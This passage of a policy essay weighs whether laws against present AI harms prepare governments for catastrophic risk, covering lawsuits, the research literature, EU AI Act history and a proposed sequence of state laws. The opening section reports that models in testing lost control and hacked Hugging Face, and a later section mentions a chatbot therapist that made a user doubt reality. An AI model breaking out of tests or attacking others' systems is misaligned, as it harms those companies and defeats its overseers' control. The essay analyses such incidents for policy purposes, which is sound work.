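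Bonta took a similar view when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blaming a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are not specific to AI. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

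The suit shows both what ordinary law can do and where it falls short. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer would produce a much larger sum, and an order to change its testing could cost even more.

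Computer-crime law is poorly suited to this attack because it mostly punishes people who intend to break in, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Two pending bills would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. One is from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and the other is from Lori Trahan. The sponsors evidently think existing liability law leaves gaps.

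Lawsuits also depend on someone finding out what happened. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages. A duty to report failures during testing would make such facts easier to obtain, and would help victims of ordinary hacking as much as people worried about an AI takeover.

Ordinary law protects much less well against a catastrophe. California sued four months after the attack, which is tolerable when the victim is a company that has recovered. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so the threat of damages deters less as the possible harm grows. Someone has to check the safeguards beforehand, which takes time to arrange. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws expected AI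 to advance faster than governments could act, and so in September asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that a focus on present harms weakens preparation for catastrophe would be much stronger if a committee dropped a hearing on frontier models to make room for one on deepfakes, if an agency moved its model testers to fraud cases and left their work undone, or if a foundation rejected a biosecurity grant so it could fund audits of hiring software. None of the 2026 cases described here provides evidence of such a trade-off. The closest precedent is Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but the bill's neglect of smaller models was only one of his reasons.

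Researchers could use Hoes and Gilardi's published data to check whether participants who read about present harms rated catastrophe as less likely than the control group did. Lower ratings would support the claim that a focus on present harms reduces public concern about catastrophe, but not the claim that it affects legislatures or budgets.

Congress will provide a better test in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight of three AI subjects: how companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and how the administration handled Nvidia's chip exports. If a committee postponed its work on safety incidents to make time for surveillance, a present harm would have displaced preparation for catastrophe. If it postponed that work to investigate chip exports, a third subject could displace both present harms and preparation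 for catastrophe.

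## Choosing an order: present-harm rules as a first step toward governing catastrophic risk

Work on present harms might help legislators prepare for a catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that outrage over teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots could produce laws on safety testing, independent audits, liability and transparency. Regulators could then build on those laws to deal with catastrophic risks.

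According to the stepping-stone argument, rules against present harms create five things that catastrophe policy will need: incident reporting, auditors with legal access to records, trained regulators, court rulings on liability, and public demand for action. An adviser who accepts this argument can put the more popular present-harm bills first without giving up on preventing catastrophe, but each of the five carries over only partly to catastrophe policy.

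### What carries over

A state that requires chatbot companies to report when users are seriously harmed needs a form, a deadline and someone to read the reports. It can use all three for reports of a model breaking into another company's computers, but only if the law requires those reports and covers models still in testing, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Bias audits are less useful as preparation for auditing catastrophic risk than the shared name suggests. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool recommends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women. She can work this out from the employer's records without ever seeing the model, but she can't tell from it whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent. For that, she would need access to the developer's model and chemists who could judge its answers. She could reuse the legal arrangements, such as who may demand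 records, how auditors protect trade secrets and what happens when a company refuses, but these would help only if the law gave her rights against the developer as well as the employer.

Regulators who have spent two years on discrimination cases will know how to read a company's technical documents and how to tell when its lawyers are stalling. But they won't know virology, and they may have too many complaints to take on anything new. AI companies can also hire away the best of them by paying far more than a state does.

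Court rulings on present harms are useful later if they settle when a developer is liable for what other people do with its model. They can also set a bad precedent. If a judge lets a model's developer put all the blame on the company that built a chatbot with it, a later developer will cite that ruling in a case about a weapon.

Public demand is the least predictable of the five, because people who campaigned for one law may go home once they get it.

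### Why the two kinds of risk are connected

Researchers were linking present and catastrophic risks well before the 2023 letters. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to treat near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, which could affect long-term outcomes. They also argued that people working on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

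Prunkl and Whittlestone added that researchers can miss the lasting effects of present systems if they associate long-term effects only with advanced AI. For example, they asked whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could irreversibly affect inequality. This is a good reason to keep the future in mind while working on present harms, but it doesn't show which rules should come first.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested how the two groups could support the same rule. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they settle on a practical measure while leaving their deeper disagreement alone, as governments did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It suits cases where the disagreement looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas proposed four areas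 for it:

- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse
- military uses of AI
- protecting public debate from AI-made disinformation
- limits on systems that secretly shape what people see and believe

Some people think experts have more influence when they present a united front. In the 1960s, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, whereas a public feud in 2003 may have weakened nanotechnology researchers' influence on policy. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate the claim but are only weak evidence for it.

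Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements fail. Allies who never discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. For instance, both groups might support incident reporting but disagree about whether a failed test counts as an incident. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. If allies agree only that developers should be "responsible", they have postponed their argument without establishing a rule. Stix and Maas therefore want the agreement to name a specific policy.

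Their proposal also differs from the stepping-stone argument because it gives both groups something in one law now. Under the stepping-stone approach, people worried about catastrophe have to wait for a second law that may never pass.

### When a present harm is part of the catastrophe

Some present harms may contribute to catastrophic risk directly, regardless of what institutions the rules against them create. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. They suggest that AI systems that choose what people see online could spread falsehoods about vaccines and weaken the response to a pandemic, and that an AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers and tempt developers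 to neglect safety.

They offer this as a hypothesis and don't estimate the size of any effect. They also mostly leave out ways AI could reduce the same dangers, so the paper can't show whether present AI raises existential risk on balance. Their diagram traces seven kinds of connection, including surveillance, corporate lobbying and disinformation, but not biased hiring software or ordinary fraud. Their argument would therefore give an adviser reason to raise the priority of only some present harms.

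*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions over many years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

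Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. She also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody finds the thresholds, an adviser can't tell which present-harm law would do most to keep society away from them.

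Her proposals for governance are more useful to someone choosing an order. For accumulative risk, she wants regulators in separate sectors to share data and watch for harms that compound, as financial regulators do with risks to the whole banking system. A state that trains a health regulator and a labour regulator to deal with AI has begun to build such a network. For decisive risk, she wants central control of advanced AI, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and monitoring by sector can't replace it. Someone who finds accumulative risk more plausible therefore has a better reason to start with present harms than someone who fears a sudden takeover.

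### What moves people, and what the laws would do

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings could create public demand. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers wanted messages that would make people likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

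Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Scores varied least among messages about children, so exact wording matters less for a campaigner who chooses that theme. The mental health average was low mostly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

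The paper's summary describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuades. Respondents chose between messages but didn't sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job risk with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

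The middling score for weapons messages suggests that more people would respond to a frontier-risk law if it aimed to prevent an engineered pandemic and didn't mention extinction. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, whom campaigners may not usually approach.

The researchers write as members of the AI safety community and want mobilizing people over everyday harms to lead to policy on catastrophic risk. That makes their advice to talk about jobs and children more striking, but it could also tempt campaigners to hide their aims. Parents who supported a bill to protect children could reasonably feel misled if its sponsors cared mainly about something else.

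The most popular theme may produce the laws least useful for catastrophe policy. Someone afraid of losing a job might want retraining, unemployment benefits or notice of layoffs. These could do a lot of good, but a retraining scheme doesn't create an auditor or give anyone access to a model. A child-safety law could require companies to test chatbots before release, which is closer to what catastrophe policy needs, but it could also require only age checks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns might achieve only shallow measures like these, or provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

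### How Europe's law on uses came to cover models

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of the stepping-stone argument. According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and sorted them into four levels of risk. Hiring software faced strict duties because of how employers used it. A model that could write a poem or a computer program had no obvious place in that scheme.

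Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* reports that provisions on general-purpose AI began to emerge in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called the first version a "double-edged sword". On its own, the change would have let companies avoid assessments for the systems that most needed them, but it also made it possible to write duties specifically for those systems later.

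BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that including general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act would mean regulating a whole technology instead of its risky uses. During the final negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the underlying models, but the European Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, according to Agence Europe. The deal of 9 December 2023 covered general-purpose models and created an AI Office to help apply the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

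This history supports part of the argument. When ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose models urgent, European negotiators already had a bill they could add to. Congress had no comparable bill, and the United States still has no comprehensive AI law.

The EU AI Act's history doesn't support the claim that governments first learn by enforcing rules on present harms. Negotiators added the duties on models before anyone had enforced the Act's rules on hiring or credit. Because the Omnibus postponed those rules, the duties on models have taken effect before most of the rules on present harms. Regulators may use what they learn from frontier models to supervise hiring software. The newer powers aren't secure either. Agence Europe reports that a Council draft revising the Act would make it optional for the AI Office to act on a reasonable suspicion.

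### First laws without a second

American privacy law shows that decades can pass after a narrow first law without a broader one. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC wrote detailed rules, trained staff and won settlements from large companies. Yet Congress passed no general privacy law for adults in the next 25 years. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, partly because members disagreed about overriding state laws such as California's.

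That first law gave the country experienced regulators and many enforcement cases, but these evidently weren't enough to bring about a wider law. It may also have weakened the campaign for one by protecting the most sympathetic victims, though nobody can show that adults would have done better without it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act could follow the same course, since it gave the FTC no power to examine an AI model.

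In Colorado, the first law came closer to exhausting legislators' willingness to regulate AI. They spent much of two years arguing over their 2024 discrimination law before replacing it with a weaker one. Legislators elsewhere could have concluded that AI bills bring lawsuits and lobbyists. But Colorado's legislators hadn't given up on regulating AI altogether, since they also passed a chatbot law in 2026.

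### A sequence for a small legislature

Suppose a state's legislature meets for three months a year, and its attorney general has one lawyer who understands technology. The state can't design a system for testing frontier models, but it can copy what larger states have written and prepare people to use it.

| Session | What to pass | What to attach |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Child-safety rules for chatbots, including testing before release | Reports of serious safeguard failures, in use or in testing; access to test records held by the chatbot company and its model supplier; a fee that pays for two technical staff |
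| 2028 | Published safety plans for frontier developers, in California's format | Protection for employees who report dangers; copies of incident reports filed in other states |
| 2029 | Outside audits of frontier developers | Acceptance of audits carried out for Illinois, so that companies don't pay twice |

Chatbot rules come first because children's safety has broad support and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would leave in place state laws that protect minors. The attachments are riskier, since Utah's HB 286 combined child protection with frontier duties and failed. The sponsor should therefore attach only clauses that also protect children. For example, a duty to report every serious safeguard failure would cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a model that escapes from a test. If opponents attack the reporting of test failures, the sponsor can move that clause to the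 2028 bill and keep the two staff.

If each law in this sequence takes effect a year after it passes, audits would begin in 2030, too late for anyone who shares Jacob Coxon's fear of a catastrophe by the end of the decade. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243 within weeks of each other in 2025. A small state could also move faster by introducing the 2028 bill in 2027, with 2028 as a fallback.

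The earliest sign that the second step isn't coming would appear in the first budget after the chatbot law passes. If legislators collect the fee but leave the two technical posts empty, nobody will be able to use the new reports or records. A second sign would be if the committee holds another hearing on age checks in the 2028 session but none on safety plans for frontier developers. In that case, supporters of catastrophe policy should stop counting the chatbot law as preparation and campaign for the frontier bill separately.
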